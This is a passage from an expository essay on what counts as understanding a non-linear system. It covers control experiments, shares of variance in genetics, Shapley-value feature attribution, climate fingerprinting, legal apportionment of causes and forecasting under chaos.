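Suppose there are no random changes, the last output was 6,000 tons, and the manager hires 800 workers. The factory produces 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If she keeps the same 800 workers, it then produces 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, or 6,000 tons. Output will alternate between the two as long as she keeps the workforce the same, so the same decision seems to have unpredictable effects. To steer the factory, she has to choose a workforce halfway between the target and the last output. After an output of 6,000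 tons, that would be 750 workers, so she has to settle for 700 or 800.

The system is linear between its limits. Another 100 workers add 2,000 tons to the next output, whatever the last output was. The limits make the system non-linear, and half of the 144 combinations of workforce and last output would take the next output past them. But a manager who stays near the target never reaches the limits, so the difficulty there comes only from feedback and noise.

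People still find the task hard. Buchner and colleagues gave 38 students two blocks of 30 rounds and counted any output from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target. The students hit the target in about 8 rounds of the first block and 9 of the second. If the random changes are as likely to raise output as to lower it, someone who knows the equation can expect to hit the target in about 25 rounds out of 30.

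Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

Many of the questions were what-if questions, the kind the ability account treats as the test of understanding. For example, if output is now 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers next, what will the output be? (The equation gives 12,000 tons.) Practised managers resemble the old fisherman who manages his lake well but can't say how. Dienes and Berry (1997) likewise conclude that people can learn to bring a complex system to a target and keep it there without being able to describe in their own words how to make the decisions.

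Berry and Broadbent also found signs that people who controlled the system better gave worse answers. Nine of the ten correlations between how well people controlled it and how well they answered were negative, but only one of them was statistically significant by itself. The average of all ten was also significant. Some psychologists took this as evidence for two competing kinds of learning, one conscious and one not. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Good managers keep the factory near the target, so they see fewer of the ways it can behave than bad managers, who let it move across its whole range and learn what happens there.

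In the second block of their first experiment, students who had seen more different changes of state hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between these two scores was only −0.10, which is not significant. A statistical analysis then separated out ten students, most of whom did very well or very badly at both tasks. Among the other 28, the correlation between the scores was −0.73. This result is partly a product of the split, which was based on the same two scores. But the split did not use the number of changes seen, and students in this group who had seen more changes still tended to hit the target less often and answer more questions correctly.

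Buchner and colleagues' second experiment complicates the explanation that seeing more of the system helps people answer questions about it. Some of its 81 participants had a new target in every block, and the rest kept the same one. Those with changing targets saw more of the system, about 40 different changes of state compared with 31, but answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. They did relatively well on questions about extreme workforces, where a simple rule about the limits gives the answer. Seeing more cases evidently isn't enough if people don't remember them or find a rule that connects them.

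People may consciously know a rule even if they can't describe it, and *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how difficult it is to test for such knowledge. But for judging understanding, the range of situations the knowledge covers matters more than whether it is conscious. Good control near 9,000 tons is evidence of what a manager knows about the factory near that level, but the same manager may not know what to do if the target changes to 3,000 tons.

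### Accumulation and simulated communities

People have trouble with systems that change over time, even without feedback or noise. Suppose that 10, 12, 8, 6 and 4 people enter an empty shop in five successive minutes, while 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 leave. At the end of each minute the shop contains 8, 16, 18, 17 and 12 people. More people enter in the second minute than in any other, but the shop is fullest after the third, because more people still enter than leave during that minute.

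In 2009 Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman reported that many highly educated adults misjudge how a total changes as things are added and removed. People tend to assume that the total follows the pattern of the inflow or outflow, for example that a shop is fullest when the most people are entering. The researchers ruled out poor graph reading, an unfamiliar setting and lack of motivation as the cause. In 2016 Helen Fischer and Gonzalez found fewer errors when the task drew attention to the system as a whole rather than its separate parts. The mistake therefore depends partly on how people approach the problem, which requires only addition and subtraction.

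The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage much more complicated systems. In one simulation, they directed the development of Tanaland, a fictional region in Africa. Many improved medical care and the food supply, and the population grew until the food ran out. In another, each participant governed a small town for ten simulated years. The more successful participants asked more questions about causes and were more likely to test their assumptions.

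These simulations resemble real communities more than a sugar factory does, but their results are harder to interpret. Nobody can easily work out how well a perfect ruler of Tanaland would have done, so there is no standard like the 25 rounds out of 30. The famines also don't show that people failed because the system was non-linear. The rulers had to cope with accumulation and feedback as well, which people struggle with even in much simpler, linear systems.

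### Explanations from AI systems

Access to other people's knowledge can also raise confidence. Wilson describes experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb on made-up phenomena. People rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher when they read that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to obtain. Since the phenomena were invented, people can't have learned how they worked.

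*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI systems will strengthen this effect as they make answers easier to get, especially if people mistake an AI's shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible given the earlier experiments, but the essay does not test it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025, when they tested how much people trust language models' answers. People who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The experiment measured trust in single answers, so it does not show whether such explanations help people predict how a system will behave.

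### Which abilities came apart

Ylikoski's three demonstrations of understanding are control, prediction and explanation. In the sugar factory, practice improved control but not answers to what-if questions, which test prediction, while instruction improved those answers but not control. In the studies of devices, people could control zippers, which they used every day, but could not explain them as well as they had expected. The shop problem tested only prediction, and many people who could read the flows correctly still got the total wrong. Tanaland tested mainly control, so we can't infer from a ruler's failure there how well she could have predicted or explained what happened.

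## Dividing an outcome among its causes

The people in these experiments showed how well they understood a system by what they could do with it. Scientists who claim to understand a system more often cite a number about the system itself, frequently the share of an outcome that they assign to each cause. Geneticists report how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences. According to *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attributes more than half of the warming of recent decades to human influences. Programmers divide the output of a neural network among the features of its input. Even if these shares are correct, they are evidence of understanding only to the extent that someone can use them to answer what-if questions,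 and interactions among the causes can make that impossible.

### Bricks and mortar

A trait's heritability is the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin points out that a simple environmental change can completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 100 per cent. For example, doctors control phenylketonuria, an inborn error of metabolism, with a special diet. People often assume that changing the environment will have little effect on a highly heritable trait. Lewontin thinks this fallacy comes from how geneticists calculate heritability, as well as from ignorance of genetics.

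He first distinguishes choosing among rival causes from analysing causes that act together. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

Genes and environment combine like the bricks and the mortar, so geneticists divide up the variation instead. They ask how much of a plant's deviation from the average height goes with its genes and how much with its environment. The standard technique is the analysis of variance, which Lewontin writes as

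Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Here Y is the height of one plant and μ is the average height in the population. G is the average height of all plants with the same genotype (genetic make-up), and E is the average height of all plants in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the deviation that plants with this genotype in this environment share but the previous two terms don't cover, and e is whatever remains. If every genotype is spread over the environments in the same proportions, the variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) also splits into one part for each term.

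The equation is true of any population, because GE and e include whatever the other terms leave out. It also measures the environment only by its effect on height. If the environmental part is small, the analysis can't show whether the environments hardly differ or the plants hardly respond to them. Most importantly, G, E and μ are averages over the plants and environments in the population, so the results can change when the population does. Lewontin therefore calls the analysis of variance a local description, one that describes a single population at one time.

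### The same plants in another climate

Suppose plants of genotype A score 10 in the cold and 20 in the heat, and plants of genotype B do the reverse. Half the plants are A and half are B, and the same share of each grows in the cold. The analysis of variance then gives very different results depending on how large that share is.

| Plants in the cold | Average of A | Average of B | Share of genotype | Share of climate | Share of interaction |
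|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 11 | 19 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 10% | 19 | 11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |

In every row, half the plants score 10 and half score 20, so the mean is 15 and the variance is 25. When 90 per cent of the plants grow in the cold, A averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and B averages 19. Both are 4 away from the mean, so the variance associated with genotype is 4² = 16, which is 64 per cent of 25. When the climates are equally common, both genotypes average 15 and the share is zero, even though every plant responds to cold and heat as before.

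Genotype accounts for 64 per cent of the variance whether 90 per cent of the plants are in the cold or 10 per cent are, but B scores higher on average in the first case and A in the second. A grower who knew only genotype's share wouldn't know which to plant. Climate's share is zero in every row, yet moving any plant from one climate to the other changes its score by 10, so a share of zero isn't evidence that a factor has no effect.

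Lewontin also criticises the psychologist Arthur Jensen for explaining genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were held constant. When the two climates are equally common, the genetic variance in the example is zero. If all the plants grew in the cold, the variance would be 25, and all of it would be genetic. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. Suppose that both genotypes score 15 in a mild climate, while A still scores 20 and B 10 in the heat. With half the plants in each climate, the variance is 12.5. Moving every plant into the heat removes the differences in climate but doubles the variance to 25.

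The norm of reaction for A and B consists of four scores, one for each genotype in each climate. With these and the proportions of the population, we can calculate every share in the table. We can't calculate the scores from the shares, because countless other sets of scores would give the same shares. This is why Lewontin thinks the norm of reaction is the real object of study.

He admits that norms of reaction are hard to obtain. Researchers can't raise the same human genotype in several environments, and few had measured norms of reaction even in plants and animals. One of his examples comes from Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, who measured how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures between 16.5 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature. Most did well at some temperatures and worse at others, and many of their survival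 curves crossed.

Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance could reveal how genes and environment affect a trait if the difference between genotypes were the same in every environment. But he thinks researchers assume too easily that it is, some because the assumption is simple and others because they find only a small interaction in their data. In the example, if 99 per cent of the plants grow in the cold, genotype accounts for 96 per cent of the variance and the interaction for only 4 per cent. A researcher might well take the interaction for a minor correction, even though the genotype that does best in the cold does worst in the heat.

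### Whether shares of variance are useless

Lewontin concludes that geneticists should stop looking for better ways to estimate useless quantities. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees that heritability depends on the population and is a poor substitute for knowing how causes act and interact. But he thinks "useless" goes too far, because a description of one population is meaningful as long as nobody mistakes it for more than that. He credits the many studies that found high heritabilities for many human outcomes with making social scientists less reluctant to consider genes at all, so the estimates helped to show that genes are among the causes.

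Lewontin concedes that the analysis of variance can help to predict how fast selection will change a population, if geneticists also divide the genetic variance into additive and non-additive parts. Such a prediction answers a what-if question, but only about the same population in the same range of environments.

Freese also doubts that norms of reaction are as helpful for people as for plants, because genes influence which environments people end up in, a point Lewontin mentions too. If employers discriminate by skin colour, an analysis of variance will count the resulting poverty as genetic. Freese adds that medical progress can have similar effects. Suppose a new treatment works only for patients who stick to a complicated routine, and inherited personality traits affect who does. The treatment could then make the disease more heritable without changing the disease's biology.

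Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises the diagrams for usually having a single environmental factor, such as temperature, along the bottom, when researchers often know only that plants grew in different places. Taylor invents heights for another of Lewontin's examples, in which two varieties grow in soil from four places. One variety reaches heights of 4, 7, 2 and 1, and the other 3, 3, 1 and 1. Place accounts for 69 per cent of the variance, and variety and interaction for about 15 per cent each. As with the yarrow cuttings, the results can't be used to predict heights in a new place, because they don't show whether the soils differ in nitrogen, acidity or something else.

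### Causal strength without shares

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, but thinks that scientists can still measure how strong a cause is. He defines the strength of a cause C as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a level to compare it with, and W stands for the background conditions, which stay the same. The strength of a fertiliser might be a plant's height with it minus the height the same plant would have reached without it, or with a cheaper brand.

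Which of two causes is stronger depends on the alternatives being compared, as Northcott shows with an imaginary table of plant heights for three breeds and three fertilisers. Better fertilisers raise the average height from 20 to 50 to 80, and better breeds raise it from 45 to 50 to 55. In an analysis of variance, fertiliser appears much more important, with a sum of squares of 5,400 compared with 150 for breed. A farmer who currently uses all the breeds and fertilisers equally has money for one change. If she can afford either to put half the field on the expensive fertiliser or to plant two thirds of it with the best breed, the fertiliser adds 7.5 units to the average height and the breed adds 2.5. But if she can afford either to raise the expensive fertiliser's share of the field only from a third to 40 per cent or to plant the best breed everywhere, the fertiliser adds 3 units and the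 breed adds 5.

The table has no interactions, so each fertiliser adds the same height to every breed. Even so, the shares of variance depend on how much the factors happen to vary. Lewontin's exception for additive effects therefore covers only differences between averages, which then reliably show what each factor does.

Northcott also doubts the common view that responsibility for a single plant's height can't be divided between genes and environment. He thinks people hold it because they compare the plant with one that has no genes or no environment. Either would have no height, so each cause gets credit for the full height. With more sensible comparisons, the two causes get different amounts of credit. For example, a plant of the best breed grown with the expensive fertiliser is 85 units tall. Having that fertiliser rather than the average one accounts for 30 of those units, and being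 that breed rather than the normal one accounts for 5.

Each of these strengths answers a what-if question, but they aren't shares of the outcome. With 2 litres of water and 3 grams of fertiliser, the imaginary plant that multiplies the two grows 6 centimetres. Removing either one would reduce growth to zero, so each has a strength of 6 centimetres. Together the strengths add up to 12 centimetres, twice what the plant grew.

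### Shapley values and their baselines

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members so that the parts add up to the total. To apply it to causes, we start with every cause at a baseline, a level chosen for comparison. We switch the causes to their actual levels one at a time and record how much the outcome changes at each step. We repeat this for every possible order, and each cause's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. In symbols, if v(S) is the outcome when only the causes in the set S have their actual levels, and there are n causes in all, then the share of cause i is

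φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of causes in S.

The plant example has only two causes, so we can add them in two orders. Let f(x, y) = xy, with x = 2 litres of water and y = 3 grams of fertiliser, and let the baseline be zero for both. In either order, the first cause added contributes nothing and the second contributes 6. Averaged over the two orders, each cause gets a share of 3.

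Now let the baseline be 1 litre and 1 gram, which give 1 centimetre of growth. If we raise the water first, growth goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 6. If we raise the fertiliser first, it goes from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 6. The water contributes 1 in one order and 3 in the other, so its share is the average, 2. The fertiliser contributes 4 and 2, so its share is 3. The shares have changed, although the plant, water and fertiliser are the same. We ask a different question when we choose a different baseline, and nothing about the plant favours one baseline over the other.

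Fixing the baseline does not solve the problem, because two plants with the same growth and the same shares can respond differently to a change in water. Suppose a second plant grows 1.5 centimetres per litre of water and 1 centimetre per gram of fertiliser, so that f(x, y) = 1.5x + y. With 2 litres and 3 grams it also grows 6 centimetres, and from a baseline of zero its shares are also 3 and 3. If we take away the water, this plant still grows 3 centimetres, but the first doesn't grow at all. If we instead add a litre, this plant grows 1.5 centimetres more and the first grows 3 centimetres more.

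A researcher could tell these two plants apart by using a second baseline, since the second plant's shares are 1.5 and 2 when measured from a baseline of 1 litre and 1 gram. With enough baselines, she could work out the whole function. She would then have a norm of reaction and could answer what-if questions without any shares.

### A theorem about neural networks

Programmers have adapted these ideas to neural networks, whose inputs may be the pixels of an image or the details of a loan application. One popular method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values and typically uses the training data as its baseline. Another, Integrated Gradients, gradually moves all the inputs from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values and adds up the effect of each along the way. For the two plants, this method gives the same shares as the Shapley values.

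People use such shares to answer what-if questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result. A rejected loan applicant might similarly want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a wide class of models, shares like these can't guarantee better answers than guessing.

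The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The input in question must also be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range that the what-if question covers. Finally, for any behaviour within that range, the class of models must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

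Suppose that a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near the present input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as the input increases, and that she decides by looking only at the shares. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is how often she recognises the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is how often she recognises the second, each measured on the model where she does worst. Tossing a coin would give one half for both, and no way of reading the shares guarantees that she does better than that.

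The proof relies on how freely models in a rich class can vary away from the present input. Suppose one plant grows 3 centimetres for every gram of fertiliser, while another grows 7 centimetres with the first gram and 1 centimetre less with each gram after that. With 2 grams, both grow 6 centimetres. Fertiliser is the only input, so completeness requires its share, measured from zero, to be 6 for both plants. But a third gram would raise the first plant's growth to 9 centimetres and lower the second's to 5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the present input and any share, some model has both.

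This result concerns the worst case, which a user's model may not be, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of curves with one input, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that under certain baselines the sign of the share doesn't match the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and changed single inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing for predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether changing it would have much effect. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input could do better on simple tables. They were also close to guessing on images, so completeness and linearity can't be the only cause of the poor results there.

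The theorem does not cover linear models or the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the present input. The gradient correctly answers questions about small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times with changed inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, in which dividing credit among single inputs fails even for very simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated, and proposes crediting groups of inputs instead. For the first plant, this would credit all 6 centimetres to water and fertiliser as a group, which is true but does not explain how they combine.

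### When the responses nearly add

Climate scientists also divide an outcome among causes in a non-linear system, but they have tested whether the effects add. They call an outside influence on the climate a forcing. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel) mostly cool it, and volcanoes and changes in the sun do some of each. Scientists run a climate model with one forcing at a time to find its fingerprint, the pattern of change it should cause. They then look for the combination of fingerprints that best matches the observations,

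Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + noise,

where Y is the observed change and each X is a fingerprint. As *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix* (2025) explains, the numbers β scale the fingerprints to fit the observed changes, and the intervals around them are the basis for conclusions about causes. If the interval for a forcing excludes zero, scientists have detected its influence. If it also includes one, the size of the response agrees with the model. Long simulations without any changes in forcing show how much the climate varies by itself, which gives the noise.

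The equation assumes that the response to all the forcings together is the sum of the separate responses. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) justifies this with linear response theory, which describes how a system responds to a small forcing. Where responses are proportional to forcings, fitting a model's fingerprints to that model's own simulated climate should give β = 1 for every fingerprint, apart from uncertainty. The paper also warns that leaving out a forcing can cause its effects to be attributed to others. *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (2026) adds that natural variability may allow attribution for some measured quantities but not others.

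Modellers can directly check the assumption that responses to different forcings add. Gillett, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *The Detection and Attribution Model Intercomparison Project (DAMIP v2.0) contribution to CMIP7*, describe simulations with only one forcing and simulations with all forcings but one. The responses add if the change with only aerosols plus the change with all forcings except aerosols equals the change with all forcings.

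*Do responses to different anthropogenic forcings add linearly in climate models?* (2015), by Kate Marvel and colleagues, compared single-forcing runs with runs that included all the forcings. According to NASA GISS's summary, *Accounting for Climate's Backseat Drivers*, the separate effects on global temperature and rainfall over the twentieth century added up to something close to the combined effect in two models. The sum matched less closely in a third model, which calculated atmospheric chemistry during the run. The main interaction involved ozone, which changed how rainfall and winds responded to the other forcings.

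The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeats an earlier conclusion that the climate's responses to separate causes add up to its combined response in the global average, but not necessarily in each region. *Nonlinear Climate Responses to Increasing CO2 and Anthropogenic Aerosols Simulated by CESM1* gives an example from a single model. In the model, autumn Arctic sea ice shrinks less under carbon dioxide and aerosols together than the sum of its separate responses would suggest, because it is more sensitive to warming from carbon dioxide than to cooling from aerosols.

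Morgenstern applied a stricter test in *Using historical temperature to constrain the climate sensitivity* and found more problems. For each of 16 models, he fitted the single-forcing runs to the model's own run with all forcings. He required a β between 0.8 and 1.2 for greenhouse gases and between 0.6 and 1.1 for aerosols. The aerosol range was lower to allow for ozone, which he had left out. Eight models failed, but only four of them also stood out when he added up the warming from the separate runs. Greenhouse gases and aerosols have had such similar histories that a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other, so some of the other four failures may not mean that the responses interact.

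The same similarity makes the shares uncertain, even in a model whose responses add. In one such model, greenhouse gases have warmed the planet by about 2 °C since 1850 and aerosols have cooled it by about 0.9 °C, for a net warming of 1.1 °C. Morgenstern best fits the observed temperatures by reducing the greenhouse warming by 30 per cent and the aerosol cooling by about 75 per cent. That leaves 1.4 °C of warming and 0.2 °C of cooling, or 1.2 °C net. The net warming is nearly the same in both estimates, but removing the aerosols would warm the planet by another 0.9 °C under the first and by only 0.2 °C under the second.

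Fingerprint studies are still much better evidence than shares of variance usually are, because scientists have tested the assumption that the responses to different forcings add together. If they do, the share of warming attributed to greenhouse gases is also the warming that would not have happened without them. This makes the share useful for policy, and Gillett and colleagues note that the Glasgow Climate Pact quoted the IPCC's assessment of the human contribution. But the tests cover forcings about as large as those of the past, and responses that add together at 1 °C of warming may not do so at 4 °C.

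Event attribution estimates how much a forcing changed the probability of one event, such as a heatwave. Scientists simulate the climate with and without human influence and count how often such a heatwave occurs. If its chance in a given year is 1 in 10 with human influence and 1 in 50 without, human influence made it five times as likely. This is Northcott's comparison with a probability as the effect, and it doesn't require the responses to add. We could also say that human influence accounts for 80 per cent of the present risk, but other causes could account for more than the remaining 20 per cent. If the heatwave also depended on dry soil, for example, wet soil might have cut the risk by 80 per cent too. Studies of very rare events may need thousands of simulations, but most models in the project that Gillett and colleagues describe will supply 5 to 10.

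### Shares in court

A court that divides damages among several parties needs shares that add up to no more than the whole, even when the causes interact. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate these shares for two risk factors, using the example of a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12 per cent for people with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent for those who only smoked, 0.67 per cent for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51 per cent for those with both. If the effects added, the risk for people with both exposures would be 1.5 per cent.

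Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without a given cause. Among workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos, the risk of cancer would have been 0.67 per cent without smoking instead of 4.51 per cent, so smoking was necessary for 85 per cent of their cancers. By the same reasoning, asbestos was necessary for 79 per cent, which brings the total to 164 per cent.

Luo and colleagues instead sort the patients by what would have happened to them under other exposures. Some would have got cancer only with both exposures, some from smoking alone, some from asbestos alone, some from either, and some in any case. The simplest rule assigns all the responsibility to an exposure that acted alone and splits it equally if the cancer required both exposures or either would have been enough. If the patient would have got cancer anyway, neither exposure is responsible. Averaged over all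 the patients who had both exposures, smoking gets 51.77 per cent of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57 per cent and the background 2.66 per cent.

The calculation assumes that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and that people with different exposures do not differ in other ways that affect their risk. Even then, the four risks don't determine how many patients are of each kind. The share who needed both exposures, for example, could be anywhere from 67 to 79 per cent. But this uncertainty doesn't change how many cases are attributed to each exposure overall. Suppose we count one more patient for whom either exposure would have been enough. To keep the four risks the same, we must also count one more who needed both, one fewer who needed only smoking and one fewer who needed only asbestos. The two added patients are each attributed half to smoking and half to asbestos, which makes up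 for the two removed.

Shapley's method gives the same result. Starting from neither exposure, smoking adds 0.83 percentage points if it comes first and 3.84 if it comes second. The average is 2.335, which is 51.77 per cent of 4.51. The proposal therefore gives Shapley values a clear meaning in this case, but it depends on choosing to split joint responsibility equally.

Luo and colleagues also try other rules. One that assigns more to the patient's own vulnerability attributes 32.55 per cent to smoking and 30.07 per cent to asbestos. A rule that penalises negligent employers more heavily attributes between 56 and 58 per cent to asbestos, and one that penalises smoking more heavily attributes between 61 and 63 per cent to smoking. Either smoking or asbestos can therefore be the main cause, depending on the rule, even though the data are the same. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule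 open, since it depends on what a court considers fair. Courts already make such choices. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), exposure at work had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, by only about 18 per cent, and the UK Supreme Court still held her employer fully responsible.

A health agency deciding how to protect workers instead needs to know how much each measure would reduce their risk. If the assumptions hold, preventing people exposed to asbestos from taking up smoking would cut their risk of lung cancer by 85 per cent, and protecting smokers from asbestos would cut theirs by 79 per cent. The agency can calculate both figures from the four risks, but not from the shares of 52 and 46 per cent.

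## Predicting what the system will do

People can understand some non-linear systems without being able to predict them, and can predict some without understanding them. Many people still treat prediction as the real test of understanding, because everyone can see when a forecast fails. A claim about a cause's share of responsibility for an outcome is hard to prove wrong, since no later event contradicts it.

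### When errors double

Take the logistic map again, this time with its growth rate r at 4, so that a population x becomes

x′ = 4x(1 − x)

in the next generation. Anyone can learn this rule in a minute, and it leaves nothing to chance. A population that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84 and then to 0.5376. One that starts at 0.3001 stays close to it for a while. After five steps the two are at 0.088 and 0.086, and after ten they are at 0.043 and 0.010. After thirteen they are at 0.988 and 0.500.

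A change of variable explains why. If we write x as sin²(πa), with a between 0 and 1, then x′ is sin²(2πa), so each step doubles a. Whenever a passes 1, we can drop the whole number, because it makes no difference to x. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. Knowing the first 13 binary digits of a means knowing it to roughly one part in 10,000. We lose one of those digits at each step and have none left after 13 steps. A measurement 10,000 times more precise gives us about 13 more digits, and so about 13 more steps. To forecast 130 steps ahead, we would need to know the starting value to about 39 decimal places.

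The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity in 1963 in a simplified model of convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. His model has three variables, and its solutions never seem to repeat. When plotted, they trace a shape with two wings. States that start close together can soon end up on different wings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

An ecologist who knows the logistic map and has measured a population to four decimal places therefore can't say whether it will be above or below 0.5 after 100 generations, but she can answer many other questions about it.

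### What theory still predicts

For almost every starting value, repeated doubling spreads a evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run. x is below 0.1 whenever a is within about 0.102 of 0 or 1, so the population spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1. It also spends about 20 per cent above 0.9, but only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. There are exceptions, such as a population that starts at exactly 0.75 and stays there, but the slightest disturbance would move it away from that value.

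The ecologist can also explain why her forecasts fail. The map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 and folds it back on itself, so neighbouring values move apart but stay in the same range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Batterman's argument that chaos requires such stretching and folding. Because she knows errors double on average, she can work out how long a forecast will be useful.

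She also knows how the chaos arises. As r increases, the two-value cycle seen at 3.1 becomes a cycle of four at about 3.449 and a cycle of eight at about 3.544. Each gap between doublings is shorter than the last, by a factor that approaches 4.669. Dividing the latest gap of 0.095 by this factor gives 0.020, so a cycle of 16 should appear at about 3.564, and it does. In the 1970s, the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered that the same factor holds for a wide class of rules whose graph is a single smooth hump. A biologist who sees a population's cycle double can therefore explain it without knowing the population's exact equation.

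In *Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Smith (2009) holds that showing why these doublings are so common at least partly explains the observed cases, and he sees nothing unusual in this use of mathematics. In his chapter *Approximate truth*, he adds that a chaotic theory can predict a great deal without being strictly true. For example, the map distinguishes populations that differ only in the twentieth decimal place, but a real pond contains a whole number of fish.

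Stephen Kellert defines chaos theory as a qualitative study of a certain kind of unstable behaviour. In *A Philosophical Evaluation of the Chaos Theory "Revolution"*, he calls chaotic behaviour "manifestly intelligible", although in ordinary speech "chaos" means disorder that nobody can make sense of. The ecologist's knowledge fits Kellert's definition. It also meets de Regt's criterion, since she can see many consequences of the theory without calculating the population's path.

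Chaos makes theories harder to test. Scientists often support a theory by making its models more realistic and their measurements more exact, then checking that the predictions move closer to the data. In a chaotic system, long-range predictions may never move closer. Rueger and Sharp argued in 1996 that scientists can test a theory more directly by using measurements to infer features of the dynamics, such as how fast nearby states separate. The ecologist could check whether the population is below 0.1 in a fifth of generations, and whether small differences double.

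She would need to check both, because a population following the rule x′ = x(3 − 4x)², which triples a instead of doubling it, would spend exactly the same share of its time in every range. She could distinguish the two rules by measuring how fast small differences grow or by testing a forecast for the next generation, since the tripling rule takes 0.3 to 0.972 instead of 0.84.

A failed forecast is therefore evidence against someone's understanding only if her theory implies that it should have succeeded. An error about the hundredth generation doesn't show whether the ecologist's rule is right, but if she measures the population accurately and still mispredicts the next generation, her rule is wrong.

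### Small errors in the equation

Real ecologists never have the exact rule. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine an apprentice who uses the logistic map to forecast the fish in a pond, where each generation lasts a week. If u stands for x(1 − x), his rule is x′ = 4u. The true rule works out as

x′ = 3.92u + 0.32u².

After one week, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005.

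The apprentice doesn't know the exact number of fish either, so he forecasts probabilities. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values through both rules and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal ranges. In their first example, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after four weeks and hardly at all after eight. They repeated this for 2,048 random starts. At eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as misleading as in the first example.

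The four-week forecasts look much better, so the apprentice opens a casino and uses them to set the odds. His customers know no more than he does. Each bets a tenth of his money on every event whose odds fall in a certain range. Frigg and colleagues gave the casino a million pounds and ran the game from each of the 2,048 starting points. Most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

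They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitive dependence on starting conditions. They consider it worse because a forecaster can allow for uncertain starting conditions by giving probabilities, but has no similar remedy for a wrong equation. They think anyone who uses a non-linear model for quantitative forecasts should first have to show that it is structurally stable, which roughly means that a small change in its equation changes its behaviour only a little.

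Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is much less serious than the butterfly effect. A system lacks structural stability if every neighbourhood of its equation contains even one equation that behaves in a qualitatively different way, and the resulting errors may be tiny. Under the butterfly effect, almost every nearby starting state quickly leads to large errors. Nabergall and colleagues point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, but astronomers predict it very well.

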